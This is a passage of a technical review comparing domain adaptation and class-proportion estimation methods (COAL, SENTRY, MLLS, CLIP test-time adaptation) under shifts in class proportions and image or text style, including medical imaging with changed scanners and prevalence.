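| MCD | 73.1 | 44.9 | 65.4 |
| Relaxed alignment | 70.5 | 53.9 | 69.5 |
| DANN | 76.0 | 56.9 | 74.5 |
| COAL | 84.3 | 58.9 | 75.9 |

On the digits, eight of the ten existing methods did worse than the source-only classifier. Tan and colleagues report that seven did worse on Office-Home, but only four did when the scores they print are averaged over the six tasks. On DomainNet, only BBSE did worse. Tan and colleagues attribute the better DomainNet results to its smaller shift in class proportions.

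In another experiment, as the class imbalance between USPS and MNIST increased in steps from none to a full reversal, MCD's accuracy fell from 91.5% to 77.2%, while COAL's fell from 93.4% to 88.1%.

### How COAL uses its own predictions

COAL represents each class by one vector, a prototype, and classifies an image by how well its features match each prototype. It also trains on its own most confident predictions for the target images. On Office-Home and DomainNet, it starts with the most confident 5% of predictions for each class and raises this share in steps to 30%.

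COAL selects the same share of images from each predicted class, so the selected images have the same class proportions as the predictions. It therefore uses the predicted class counts without correcting them, whereas SENTRY tries to make all predicted classes equally common.

To adapt to the new style, COAL uses the average entropy $H$ of its predictions on the target, which is high when images match several prototypes about equally well. Its prototypes and its feature network pursue opposite goals:

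$$\text{prototypes: } \min\ (\mathcal{L} - \alpha H), \qquad \text{feature network: } \min\ (\mathcal{L} + \alpha H),$$

where $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss on the source labels and the selected predictions, and $\alpha$ is a weight unrelated to the shift severity in RLSbench. Raising $H$ moves the prototypes towards nearby target images, and lowering it makes the features of those images more like the nearest prototype. This works only if the nearest prototype usually belongs to the right class.

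Both parts helped. On eight tasks, COAL averaged 77.4%, compared with 72.2% without training on its own predictions and 75.0% without the entropy term.

### Importance-weighted alignment on a thinned source

In *Domain Adaptation with Conditional Distribution Matching and Generalized Label Shift*, Tachet des Combes and colleagues changed the class proportions of the source instead of the target. They kept only 30% of the source images from the first half of the classes, while the targets stayed fairly balanced.

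| Accuracy with a thinned source (%) | Digits | VisDA | Office-31 | Office-Home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source-only | 75.7 | 49.0 | 75.7 | 51.3 |
| DANN | 83.2 | 52.9 | 76.2 | 51.8 |
| IW-DANN | 92.5 | 60.2 | 82.6 | 57.6 |
| IW-DANN with the true weights | 94.5 | 62.1 | 84.4 | 60.9 |

Importance weighting beat DANN by 5.8 to 9.3 points, but by only 1.2 to 2.7 points with the full source. Estimated weights scored about two points lower than known weights on three of the datasets and about three points lower on Office-Home, so the estimates were useful even though the images' style had changed.

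Nearly all the gain on the digits came from weighting the alignment. With the true weights, weighting only the alignment raised DANN's accuracy from 83.2% to 94.4%, while weighting only the classification loss raised it to 84.5%. Importance weighting thus mostly prevents the damage that alignment does when class proportions differ. Balanced sampling can prevent some of the same damage, but Tachet des Combes and colleagues did not compare the two methods.

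The shift was also mild by RLSbench's standards. If ten classes start out equally common, the chance that two randomly chosen source images belong to the same class rises from 10% to 13% after thinning. At RLSbench's most severe level, the same probability for a ten-class target averages 70% under the printed formula, or 25% if $\alpha$ is first multiplied by the number of classes.

### What SENTRY's gains consist of

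Prabhu, Khare and colleagues (2020) tested their method, SENTRY, on Tan and colleagues' DomainNet and Office-Home tasks. It had the highest average score on both. Sun and colleagues later gave scores for SENTRY, DANN and the source-only classifier that match these results after rounding, so their scores probably come from the same experiments and are not independent confirmation.

Training on randomly altered images accounts for much of SENTRY's lead. Prabhu and colleagues also ran a version that trained on the original images and used altered copies only to check whether predictions agreed.

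| Per-class accuracy (%) | Clip art to sketches (DomainNet) | Photographs to clip art (Office-Home) |
|---|---|---|
| Best competing method | 72.8 | 50.0 |
| SENTRY, trained on original images | 73.1 | 52.6 |
| SENTRY | 79.5 | 56.8 |

On the DomainNet task, the lead shrank from 6.7 points to 0.3. This fits the RLSbench result that SENTRY did not beat a source-only classifier trained on altered images.

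Pseudo-balanced resampling of the target contributed less, adding 0.9 and 0.5 points on these two tasks. SENTRY's loss function already has a term that encourages the predictions to cover all classes equally. Without that term, resampling added 2.9 and 3.7 points.

Prabhu and colleagues also adapted a network from SVHN, a set of digits in natural images, to MNIST, using increasingly imbalanced sets of unlabelled MNIST images. When the most common digit had 100 times as many images as the rarest, SENTRY reached 85.6%, the source-only classifier 68.1% and DANN 60.6%. With balanced data, SENTRY reached 92.9% and DANN 68.0%. The MNIST test set stayed the same throughout, so these scores measure how much imbalanced data disrupt adaptation, not how well the classifier fits a population with imbalanced classes.

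### When per-class accuracy rises and overall accuracy falls

Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients have pneumonia, and adaptation makes the classifier flag more people.

| | Before adaptation | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients classified correctly | 60 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Healthy patients classified correctly | 855 of 900 | 720 of 900 |
| Per-class accuracy | 77.5% | 82.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 91.5% | 80.5% |

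Adaptation finds 25 more ill patients but wrongly flags 135 more healthy ones. Per-class accuracy rises by 5 points because it averages a gain of 25 points and a loss of 15. If a share $p$ of patients is ill, the change in overall accuracy is

$$0.25\,p - 0.15\,(1-p),$$

which is negative whenever $p$ is below 37.5%. Someone who cares most about finding ill patients might still prefer the adapted classifier.

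Whether it is worth estimating the target's class proportions also depends on the score. Per-class accuracy is the accuracy on a target where all classes are equally common. Under label shift, dividing each class probability by $p_s(y)$ maximises it, so $p_t(y)$ is not needed.

BBSE may have done so badly in the tests by Tan and colleagues partly because it tries to fit the classifier to the target's proportions, while their score favours treating all classes as equally common. The new image styles also make BBSE's estimates less accurate, and the published scores do not separate the two effects. The per-class score favours COAL, which samples the source evenly, for the same reason it favours SENTRY.

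### Baselines and target labels

The benchmarks also differ in how researchers chose the settings and the moment to stop training.

| Benchmark | Change in class proportions | Main score | Choice of settings or stopping point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tan and colleagues | Opposite imbalances, or those already in DomainNet | Per-class | Existing methods tuned on one DomainNet task |
| Tachet des Combes and colleagues | Fewer source images in half of the classes | Overall | Default settings; best test accuracy during training |
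| Prabhu and colleagues | As in Tan and colleagues, plus imbalanced MNIST data | Per-class | Optimisation settings from Tan and colleagues |
| RLSbench | Random target proportions at five levels | Overall | Accuracy on held-out source data |

Tachet des Combes and colleagues reported each method's best test accuracy across epochs. They considered this fairer to DANN, whose accuracy declines as training continues. But choosing the best epoch requires target labels and hides the decline that a user without them would face. In RLSbench, choosing the stopping point with target labels added about two points on images, as much as some of the gains that Tachet des Combes and colleagues found with the full source.

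Tan and colleagues tuned the existing methods on the validation set of DomainNet's painting-to-clip-art task. DANN and similar methods did better with an alignment weight five to ten times lower than the default, and many methods were much less accurate with the default settings. The comparison may therefore overstate how well alignment methods work on DomainNet. It may also favour COAL on the digits, because COAL used different settings for SVHN than for the other digit tasks, while the existing methods kept the settings chosen on DomainNet.

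The source-only baseline also varies. On the original Office-Home benchmark, both papers below used a 50-layer ResNet, a common image network, and averaged over the same 12 tasks.

| Accuracy on Office-Home (%) | Source-only | DANN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prabhu and colleagues | 46.1 | 57.6 | +11.5 |
| Tachet des Combes and colleagues | 56.4 | 59.6 | +3.2 |

DANN's scores differ by two points between the two papers, but its apparent gain is more than three times as large in the paper with the weaker baseline. On DomainNet, Prabhu and colleagues reported the same scores as Tan and colleagues for BBSE, MCD and DANN, but a source-only accuracy of 66.8% instead of 62.5%. This higher baseline turns MCD's gain of 2.9 points into a loss of 1.4. The baseline may be stronger because Prabhu and colleagues used a modified final layer that compares normalised features with class vectors.

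### Streams whose class mix changes over time

A model that adapts while in use often receives images of the same class in a row. For example, a hospital might X-ray many pneumonia patients one week and few the next. Earlier tests by Jang and Chung and by Niu and colleagues showed that adapting an ordinary image network to a skewed class mix can make it perform worse than not adapting it.

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?*, ran a related test on CLIP, a large model trained to match images with text. CLIP classifies an image by comparing it with a phrase for each class, such as "a photo of a dog", so it needs no labelled examples of the classes, and the baseline is CLIP without adaptation. They tested more than 20 adaptation methods on photographs, sketches, corrupted images and other data. They also compared the methods that learn from earlier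 images on streams of images in which the class mix changed.

A Dirichlet distribution determines how each class's images are divided among a stream's time slots. A low concentration value puts most of a class's images into a few slots. In the most extreme stream, all the images of one class arrive before any of the next. Unlike a target in RLSbench, each stream as a whole keeps the dataset's original class proportions.

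Most methods stayed close to unadapted CLIP, though their accuracy fell as the streams became more strongly sorted. StatA and MOON, which classify a batch of images jointly, did better as the sorting increased, reaching 53.5% and 71.0% respectively on the fully sorted stream. Both methods rely on neighbouring images often sharing a class, so they would not make the same gains if the images arrived in random order.

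Huang and colleagues attribute the stability to CLIP's broad knowledge of what class names mean. Another possible reason is that many of the methods leave the network's parameters fixed and store only information about earlier images. When Huang and colleagues let a method called TPT keep updating its text prompt without resets, accuracy fell below 10% within 2,000 images and ended at about 3%. They attribute this to early errors that later updates reinforced.

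### Whether the older failures persist in CLIP

The type of network made a large difference on corrupted images. BATCLIP, which adapts CLIP's normalisation layers, raised average accuracy from 25.5% to 30.9% in a vision transformer. In a ResNet, it lowered accuracy from 11.3% to 3.2% on corrupted images and from 58.2% to 36.4% on ordinary ImageNet photographs. CLIP's ResNet uses batch normalisation and its transformer does not, which fits the finding of Niu and colleagues that batch normalisation is a major cause of failed adaptation. The default batch of 64 images also covers at most 64 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The weakness of batch normalisation therefore appears to persist in at least some versions of CLIP.

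With the transformer, TENT reached 26.9% on corrupted images and SAR reached 31.6%. Like TENT, SAR lowers the entropy of predictions, but it skips unreliable images. On the four datasets with naturally changed images, including sketches and artworks, each method improved the average by less than half a point.

Methods that estimate class proportions on a stream had mixed results. OnZeta, which estimates them from CLIP's predictions, raised accuracy on corrupted images from 25.5% to 29.4%. With BCA, which updates both its class frequencies and its description of each class, accuracy fell to 3.9%. The test does not show which of BCA's two updates failed. ImageNet's classes are equally common in the standard test set, so OnZeta's gain did not come from adapting to a real imbalance. OnZeta may instead have corrected CLIP's tendency to predict some classes too often.

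Researchers also disagree about entropy minimisation. Lafon, Vargas Hakim and colleagues argue in *CLIPTTA* (2025) that it conflicts with the way CLIP learned to match images and text, and that it can make the model drift towards wrong labels or a few classes. Huang and colleagues found entropy minimisation the strongest and most stable of the training signals they compared. They used methods that normally reset after each image, which prevents errors from accumulating.

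Han, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Label Shift Aware Adaptation for Online Zero-shot Learning with Contrastive Language-Image Pre-Training*, applied label shift correction directly to CLIP. Their method reweights CLIP's outputs with class proportions that it estimates by expectation maximisation, much like MLLS. Early in a stream, an estimate from a few images would be unreliable, so the method combines it with preset proportions $\rho(y)$:

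$$\hat p_t(y) = \lambda_i\,\bar g(y) + (1-\lambda_i)\,\rho(y), \qquad \lambda_i = \frac{i}{N}\,\lambda_0.$$

Here $\bar g(y)$ is the estimate from the first $i$ images, $N$ is the length of the stream and $\lambda_0$ is the final weight on the data. A hospital with a continuing stream of patients would have to choose $N$ itself.

Han and colleagues report consistent gains over earlier methods on 14 datasets. However, CLIP's source proportions for a new list of classes are unknown, so the method assumes that they are equal. It also assumes that each class looks the same in source and target. Han and colleagues argue that CLIP's training data are varied enough to cover most targets, but a class can be covered and still look different overall. For example, the source may contain a few blurred X-rays, while nearly all those in the target are blurred. In tests by Huang and colleagues, the transformer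 version of CLIP classified 66.7% of ordinary ImageNet photographs correctly but only 25.5% of heavily corrupted ones, so its error rates change with image quality.

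## Experiments on estimating class proportions in text under mixed shift

In RLSbench, averaging the classifier's outputs gave better estimates of class proportions than the label shift estimators when the proportions barely changed, but worse estimates when they changed a lot. González and colleagues, who studied only the estimation of class proportions, found a similar pattern in product reviews. MLLS, the best estimator under label shift, was often among the worst when all the target reviews came from a product category absent from the source.

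### Reviews, estimators and types of change

González and colleagues used Amazon reviews of books and electronics. In most experiments they counted reviews with four or five stars as positive and those with one or two as negative, and dropped three-star reviews. They represented each review by its word counts, giving more weight to rare words, and fitted logistic regression, a simple classifier, to 5,000 labelled reviews. They estimated the share of positive reviews in samples of 500. Each experiment used ten training sets per setting and 50 test samples for each degree of change.

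The experiments compared six estimators: plain counting, the corrected count, output averaging, MLLS, corrected averaging and DyS. Corrected averaging applies the correction to the classifier's probabilities. It replaces the flagged share with the average output, and the true- and false-positive rates with the average outputs for positive and negative source reviews. DyS sorts the outputs for each source class into a ten-bin histogram, then looks for the mixture of the two histograms that best matches the target's histogram.

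The study covers five types of change.

| Type of change | Example | How the experiment produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Label shift | A program trained on decimal digits meets binary numbers | More or fewer positive reviews, drawn at random |
| Global change, same class proportions | The lighting changes for a camera | A different ratio of book to electronics reviews |
| Global change, new class proportions | Twitter allows longer tweets while opinion of a politician also shifts | A different ratio and a different share of positive reviews |
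| Local change | One species of plankton multiplies within a broader class | More or fewer positive book reviews, all else fixed |
| Changed class definition | A reader stops counting some documents as relevant | A different number of stars for a positive review |

The errors below are absolute differences, in percentage points, between the estimated and true shares of positive reviews. Each is half the $\ell_1$ error.

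### What each estimator assumes

In the table, the label shift column gives the average error when the share of positive reviews changed by 50 percentage points. The category column gives the error when a classifier was trained on one product category and applied to the other, averaged over both directions, with half of the reviews positive in each category.

| Estimator | What must stay the same | Error, label shift | Error, new category |
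|---|---|---|---|
| Output averaging | The probability of each class given the review | 16.0 | 6.0 |
| Plain counting | Nothing, but the two kinds of mistake must cancel in the target | 16.7 | 8.9 |
| Corrected averaging | The average output in each class | 3.6 | 9.8 |
| Corrected count | The true- and false-positive rates | 8.9 | 11.9 |
| DyS | The distribution of outputs in each class | 3.0 | 14.9 |
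| MLLS | The class-conditional distributions, with calibrated outputs | 2.4 | 15.8 |

The ranking almost reverses between the two columns. DyS and MLLS use the most detail about how outputs are distributed within each class, which makes them accurate when each class looks the same but more prone to error when the reviews change.

A few extreme cases raise the corrected count's error under label shift. Some source samples had only 2% positive or 2% negative reviews, too few to measure the true-positive or false-positive rate well. González and colleagues found that in 46 of the 100 worst cases, the true-positive rate exceeded the false-positive rate by less than 0.05, so the correction multiplied any error by more than 20. Without such cases, the corrected count would have come close to corrected averaging and DyS.

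### New product categories with new class proportions

González and colleagues call a change in the ratio of book reviews to electronics reviews "covariate shift", and they call it "mixed covariate shift" when the share of positive reviews changes too. Their procedure for the mixed case actually produces relaxed label shift. It resamples positive and negative reviews within each category, which changes the probability of a class given a review, and output averaging requires that probability to stay the same.

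Half of the source reviews are positive in every row below.

| Source → target | Positive in target | Counting | Corrected count | Output averaging | Corrected averaging | DyS | MLLS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same category mix | 50% | 1.4 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 1.6 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Same category mix | 75% | 6.8 | 1.9 | 9.8 | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Electronics → books | 25% | 2.9 | 6.9 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 8.0 | 13.3 |
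| Electronics → books | 50% | 10.7 | 14.7 | 6.5 | 10.9 | 14.2 | 20.0 |
| Electronics → books | 75% | 23.1 | 22.5 | 21.3 | 19.0 | 18.8 | 23.6 |
| Books → electronics | 25% | 19.4 | 16.8 | 21.2 | 18.3 | 20.3 | 12.4 |
| Books → electronics | 50% | 7.0 | 9.0 | 5.5 | 8.7 | 15.5 | 11.5 |
| Books → electronics | 75% | 6.6 | 5.3 | 10.7 | 5.6 | 9.3 | 8.6 |

If the errors of plain counting have the same sign in most samples, they show roughly how the classifier's error rates changed. With the same category mix, the errors are consistent with a true-positive rate of about 0.86 and a false-positive rate of about 0.14. A classifier trained on electronics and applied to books has the same false-positive rate, but its true-positive rate falls to about 0.65, so it misses many favourable reviews. A classifier trained on books and applied to electronics has a true-positive rate of about 0.80 and a false-positive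 rate of about 0.32, so it mistakes many complaints for praise.

These rates also account for the corrected count's errors. For the change from electronics to books, the error formula for a corrected count gives

$$\hat p - p = \frac{(0.65-0.86)\,p + (0.14-0.14)(1-p)}{0.86-0.14} \approx -0.29\,p,$$

or 7, 15 and 22 points for the three targets. The printed errors are 6.9, 14.7 and 22.5.

The formula also explains why plain counting had the smallest error when 25% of the book reviews were positive. A classifier with the old error rates would have labeled too many reviews positive, because false positives outnumber missed positives when most reviews are negative. The lower true-positive rate happened to remove most of that excess. With 75% positive reviews, the lower rate added to an existing undercount, and the error grew to 23.1 points.

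### When MLLS breaks down

MLLS remained accurate under moderate changes in the mix of categories. González and colleagues used source and target shares of 25%, 50% and 75% positive reviews, which gives six combinations where the source and target shares differ. When the share of book reviews also rose or fell by 50 points, the error of MLLS stayed between 2.2 and 3.1 points in all twelve cases.

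When the category changed completely, MLLS had the smallest error in only five of the twelve cases, and corrected averaging in three. González and colleagues recommend both methods over output averaging when class proportions also change, but their recommendation fits partial changes of category better than complete ones.

Estimation error rose sharply when the last overlap between source and target disappeared. In the electronics-to-books direction with balanced classes, the error of MLLS was 3.0 points when the share of books changed by 50 points, 7.1 at 80, 11.0 at 90 and 20.0 at 100.

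The results at 90 points combine two situations. In the first, the source contains only electronics reviews and 90% of the target reviews are about books. In the second, 10% of the source reviews and all of the target reviews are about books. The corrected count's error averaged 8.3 points over the two. If electronics reviews in the target cause no error on average, the first situation should produce about nine tenths of the 14.7-point error for a complete change, or 13.2 points, which leaves about 3.4 points for the second. Including 500 book reviews among the 5,000 labelled source reviews would then have removed about three quarters of the 14.7-point error.

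### When averaging is the better choice

Output averaging had the smallest error whenever the class proportions stayed the same, whatever the change in category. This agrees with Tasche's theory. But the advantage was small unless the category change was nearly complete, and the method had large errors when the proportions changed.

When the source is balanced and the share of books changes by 50 points, output averaging has an error 1.0 to 1.6 points lower than MLLS if the target is also balanced, but 7.7 to 9.9 points higher if 25% or 75% of the target is positive. If these are the only two possibilities, MLLS has the lower expected error when the chance that class proportions have changed is above roughly one in eight.

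When the category changed completely but the class proportions stayed constant, output averaging beat MLLS by 6.0 to 13.5 points. It could still beat MLLS when the proportions also changed, as it did in the move from electronics to books with both 25% and 75% positive reviews in the target.

A user would need to know which kind of change has occurred, but González and colleagues say there is no general way to identify it reliably.

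### Changes within one class

In the local experiment, books and electronics each supply half of the source reviews, but two thirds of the positive reviews are about books and two thirds of the negative ones are about electronics. González and colleagues then add or remove only positive book reviews, so the negative reviews stay the same. When the share of positive reviews falls to 25%, no positive book reviews remain. When it rises to 75%, about 89% of the positive reviews are about books.

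Compared with label shift of the same size, this change made the corrected methods and MLLS less accurate, while plain counting and output averaging became more accurate. González and colleagues published these errors only as charts. An example with invented rates shows how both effects can happen. Suppose the classifier recognises 90% of positive book reviews and 75% of positive electronics reviews, and mislabels 15% of negative reviews as positive. Its overall true-positive rate on the source data is 85%.

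| Share positive in target | Type of change | Plain count | Corrected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | Label shift | 32.5% | 25.0% |
| 25% | Local change | 30.0% | 21.4% |
| 75% | Label shift | 67.5% | 75.0% |
| 75% | Local change | 70.0% | 78.6% |

Under label shift, plain counting gives estimates too close to one half, and the correction removes this error exactly. The local change makes positive reviews harder to recognise when they are rare and easier when they are common, which moves the plain count towards the true proportion. The correction still adjusts by the full amount, so it overshoots in both directions. González and colleagues stress that plain counting improved by luck. If the source had contained more positive reviews of electronics than of books, the same procedure could have made plain counting's errors larger.

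They also report that MLLS becomes unstable under this kind of change, which they expect in many real uses. A plankton survey, for example, may group many species into a few broad classes, and one species can multiply while the others stay constant. If the classifier distinguished the species, this would be ordinary label shift. Splitting broad classes into known subclasses before training might therefore help, but the study did not test this, and each subclass would need its own labelled examples.

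### A changed definition of the classes

In the last experiment, González and colleagues gave all five star ratings equal shares and changed the number of stars that makes a review positive. If a positive review needs at least three stars in the source and four in the target, the true share of positive reviews falls from 60% to 40%. The texts do not change, so an estimator that uses only the texts will stay near 60%, about 20 points too high. Every method failed, as González and colleagues had expected. The new definition can be learned only from new labels, so more unlabeled target data would not help.

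Changing the definition of a positive review can still seem to improve an estimate. González and colleagues also fixed the share of positive reviews at 50% in the source and 75% in the target. When the definition stayed the same, output averaging underestimated the target's share by about 15 percentage points. When the target used a stricter definition, the classifier wrongly called some middling reviews positive, which partly cancelled the underestimate.

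### The LeQua 2024 competition

All these results come from two classes, one collection of reviews, word-count features and one type of classifier. The experiments also measured only the estimated proportions, not how much each error would matter after reweighting. A later competition used the same two product categories but replaced the word counts with features from a neural language model, and the effect of the category nearly disappeared.

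*An Overview of LeQua 2024, the 2nd International Data Challenge*, by Esuli, Moreo and colleagues, describes four tasks. One has label shift with two classes. Another, also with two classes, draws both the share of positive reviews and the share of book reviews at random for each of 5,000 test samples of 250 reviews.

| Estimator | Average error, label shift only | Average error, both changes |
|---|---|---|
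| MLLS | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| KDEy | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| Corrected count | 2.6 | 3.1 |
| Corrected averaging | 2.4 | 3.1 |
| Plain counting | 8.0 | 8.3 |
| Output averaging | 10.2 | 10.7 |

KDEy works like DyS but uses smooth curves instead of histograms. The two columns are not strictly comparable, because the label shift task drew on all product categories and had its own training set.

The competition's official score divides each error by the true share of the class, so mistakes about rare classes count for more. By that score, the extra change raised the error of the simpler corrections from 0.16 to 0.26 for the corrected count and from 0.13 to 0.29 for corrected averaging, but raised the error of MLLS only from 0.111 to 0.115.

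Esuli and colleagues think the features weakened the category change, because the language model that produced them captured sentiment more than topic. The source data may be another reason, because the competition did not test a completely new category. The source was 90% book reviews and 10% electronics reviews, so the classifier had already seen about 500 electronics reviews, the same number that made such a difference in the earlier experiment.

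The organisers also gave every team 1,000 development samples that had both kinds of change and came with their true class proportions. Teams and organisers used these samples to choose settings, and one team also trained a neural network on some of them. A user with a single unlabelled target has no comparable samples, so their errors would probably be larger than the small ones in the table.

In a task with five star ratings, each sample contained 200 reviews of one product. Esuli and colleagues classify this as label shift, but reviews of a kettle and a novel use different words, so the appearance of each class probably changed too. The error measure runs from 0 to 1 and penalises estimates more for putting reviews further from their true rating. Output averaging had an error of 0.067, compared with 0.111 for MLLS and 0.119 for the corrected count. Esuli and colleagues say averaging did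 well because class proportions changed only modestly between real products. When they gave each range of average ratings equal weight, the differences between the methods were not statistically significant.

### Estimators proposed in 2025 and 2026

New estimators still tend to start from pure label shift or pure covariate shift. Moreo (2025), in *On the Interconnections of Calibration, Quantification, and Classifier Accuracy Prediction*, notes that quantification research has concentrated on label shift and includes few experiments on covariate shift. He also proves that a perfect method for estimating class proportions, calibrating a classifier on the target data or predicting its accuracy there would solve the other two problems as well. An estimator of class proportions that is reliable under any kind of shift would therefore also give a classifier's accuracy on unlabelled data.

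*Distribution Matching for Graph Quantification Under Structural Covariate Shift* (2026) extends methods from the same family as DyS to networks, for example to estimate opinions when the labelled people come from a different part of the network than the rest. It covers only pure covariate shift, not the combination that González and colleagues created by resampling each class.

Kimura's method keeps the label shift assumption but returns a range of plausible proportions instead of a single estimate. It also assumes that similar classes, such as cars and buses, have similar proportions and similar patterns of error. The range accounts for the limited number of source and target examples, but not for a change in error rates between source and target. For the classifier trained on electronics and applied to a set of book reviews, more data would narrow the range around roughly 35% positive,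 although the true share is 50%.

Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026), in *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, propose a method called LEIP, which works in three steps:

1. It accepts the predictions for the examples about which the classifier is most confident and counts their classes.
2. It goes through the remaining examples from most to least confident. It reweights each one using the current class counts, predicts its class and adds that prediction to the counts.
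3. It reweights all examples with the final counts and counts the predicted classes once more.

Experiments with LEIP used the image sets MNIST and CIFAR-10 under Dirichlet label shift, with 50 draws per setting. On CIFAR-10 with $\alpha = 1$ for each class, 2,500 validation images and a calibration method that corrects each class separately, LEIP's estimated weights had a mean squared error of 0.00057, compared with 0.00123 for MLLS and 0.00147 for RLLS. Without calibration, RLLS had a lower error than LEIP under the same shift (0.00255 versus 0.00283).

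Better estimates did not reliably produce a better classifier, even under pure label shift. At $\alpha = 0.1$, where one or a few classes dominate the target, reweighting slightly raised accuracy but clearly lowered average per-class recall. At milder shifts, it made no significant difference to accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues leave relaxed label shift to future work. LEIP could be vulnerable to it because each prediction affects the ones that follow. If a new style makes the classifier less confident about one class, fewer examples of that class enter the initial count. The reweighting then makes the class less likely for the remaining examples, and each one wrongly assigned to another class lowers the count further.

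## Medical imaging experiments with changed prevalence and changed scanners

Most medical imaging experiments change either the scanner or the disease prevalence and keep the other roughly fixed. Changing only the scanner can make a classifier no better than guessing. When only the prevalence changes, correcting for it works well if the new prevalence is known. The few experiments that change both show that this correction can fail, but they provide little information about how far off the estimated prevalence is.

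### Changing only the scanner

Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, trained networks on seven public datasets of X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans. They divided each dataset into two groups by scanner manufacturer, trained on one group and tested on held-out patients from both. They measured the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen positive image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5.

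They report that performance fell in all but three of fourteen settings, although their table lists only thirteen. These are seven of them, with each AUC averaged over ten training runs:

| Task | Training scanner | AUC, same manufacturer | AUC, other manufacturer | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, tumour | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.505 | −0.286 |
| Prostate MRI, tumour | Other | 0.692 | 0.657 | −0.035 |
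| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Manufacturer 5 | 0.917 | 0.801 | −0.116 |
| Chest X-ray, enlarged heart | Manufacturer 3 | 0.898 | 0.880 | −0.018 |
| Breast MRI, tumour stage | GE | 0.836 | 0.764 | −0.072 |
| Breast MRI, tumour stage | Siemens | 0.791 | 0.796 | +0.005 |
| Lung CT, malignancy | Other | 0.943 | 0.895 | −0.048 |

The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-rays and −0.02 for CT. Guo and colleagues attribute the small loss on CT to its more standardised machines. MRI had a larger average loss than X-rays only because of one network, which was trained on Siemens prostate scans. Without that network, the average for MRI is −0.034.

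A change in the share of positive images cannot by itself explain these losses, because the AUC compares images in pairs, one positive and one negative. But the two groups may contain different kinds of patients. For example, the prostate scans came from three Dutch centres.

Losses of this size also matter for estimating prevalence. With the same symbols as before ($t$ and $f$ for the source's true- and false-positive rates, $t'$ and $f'$ for the target's), the corrected count is

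$$\hat p = \frac{(f'-f) + (t'-f')\,p}{t-f}.$$

When the true prevalence $p$ rises by one percentage point, the estimate rises by $(t'-f')/(t-f)$ points. If the classifier does no better than chance on the new scanner, $t' = f'$ and the estimate is the same whether 5% or 50% of the patients are ill. The prostate network with an AUC of 0.505 is close to this case.

A classifier can also keep its AUC on a new scanner but make many more mistakes at its usual cutoff, because the scanner may raise or lower all the scores together. Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found this in breast cancer screening. They set the cutoff on images from a Hologic scanner in the UK, 2.5% of which showed cancer, then applied the classifier to images from three other manufacturers. Biopsies had confirmed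 the cancers.

The remedy, unsupervised prediction alignment, rescales the classifier's scores so that their overall distribution matches the one on the reference scanner. It needs no labels from the new scanner. The table gives Youden's index, the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which also appears in the formula for the corrected count.

| New scanner | Images with cancer | Index before alignment | Index after alignment |
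|---|---|---|---|
| IMS Giotto, Hungary | 1.8% | 0.295 | 0.651 |
| Siemens, UK | 1.9% | 0.599 | 0.594 |
| GE, UK | 1.8% | 0.644 | 0.640 |

Alignment more than doubled the index on the Hungarian scanner. On the other two scanners, it barely changed the index but largely restored the intended balance between missed cancers and false alarms. About 250 unlabelled cases from the new scanner were enough for alignment.

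The uncorrected scores from the Hungarian scanner would have given poor estimates of prevalence. If the index on the reference scanner was about 0.65, a ten-point rise in prevalence would have raised the corrected count by only 4.5 points.

Alignment treats every change in the scores as an effect of the scanner. That did little harm here, because the share of cancers hardly differed between the datasets. Suppose instead that 10% of patients at the first hospital have pneumonia and the classifier flags 18%. After alignment, it will also flag 18% at the second hospital. If 30% of patients there have pneumonia, the classifier can find at most 60% of them, even if it never flags a healthy person. Any prevalence estimated from the aligned scores will also stay near 10%. Label shift correction instead treats every change in the scores as an effect of prevalence.

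### Changing only the prevalence

Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023), in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, studied 30 medical classification tasks, 24 of them with two classes. They simulated use in new settings by drawing samples with different class proportions from the same data. As the proportions moved further from those in development, the classifiers' probabilities became less accurate, their decision cutoffs were further from the best ones, and performance metrics measured in development became a poorer guide to performance in use.

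Reweighting theory shows how large these three effects can be. Take a calibrated classifier with a balanced source, a true-positive rate of 0.9 and a false-positive rate of 0.1, and apply it where 10% of patients are ill:

| | 50% ill | 10% ill |
|---|---|---|
| Real chance of illness at an output of 0.90 | 90% | 50% |
| Cutoff with the highest accuracy | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| Share of flagged patients who are ill (precision) | 90% | 50% |

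The effect on precision also appears in practice, as in *Deep learning-based identification of aberrant anterior tibial artery on knee MRI*, a Brazilian study of an unusual artery position. The condition was present in 37.7% of the development scans, because the researchers had deliberately included many such cases, but in only 37 of the 617 external test scans (6.0%). Precision fell on the external data, while sensitivity and AUC stayed high. The same drop in prevalence would reduce a classifier's precision from 92% to 55% even if its true-positive rate stayed at 0.95 and its false-positive rate at 0.05.

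Godau and colleagues propose a workflow with five steps:

1. Estimate the prevalence at the new site.
2. Recalibrate the classifier's outputs for that prevalence.
3. Choose a performance metric that takes the new prevalence into account.
4. Set the decision rule accordingly.
5. Validate the classifier on external data.

The workflow improved decisions and performance estimates, but Godau and colleagues did not test it on images whose appearance had changed. They state that they ignore changes in image acquisition and in how a disease appears. They also supplied the true prevalence, or a slightly altered value, instead of estimating it from the classifier's outputs. The experiments therefore show that the later steps work when the prevalence from the first step is nearly correct. A new scanner could cause a much larger error in the prevalence estimate than the small ones they tested, as in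 the earlier example where cloudier images raised the estimate from 10% to 21%.

In a longer journal article, *Navigating prevalence shifts in image analysis algorithm deployment* (2025), the group added experiments on the first step and concluded from 30 tasks that one can estimate prevalence accurately and reliably from data without new labels. The abstract makes this claim only for prevalence shift, not for changed scanners.

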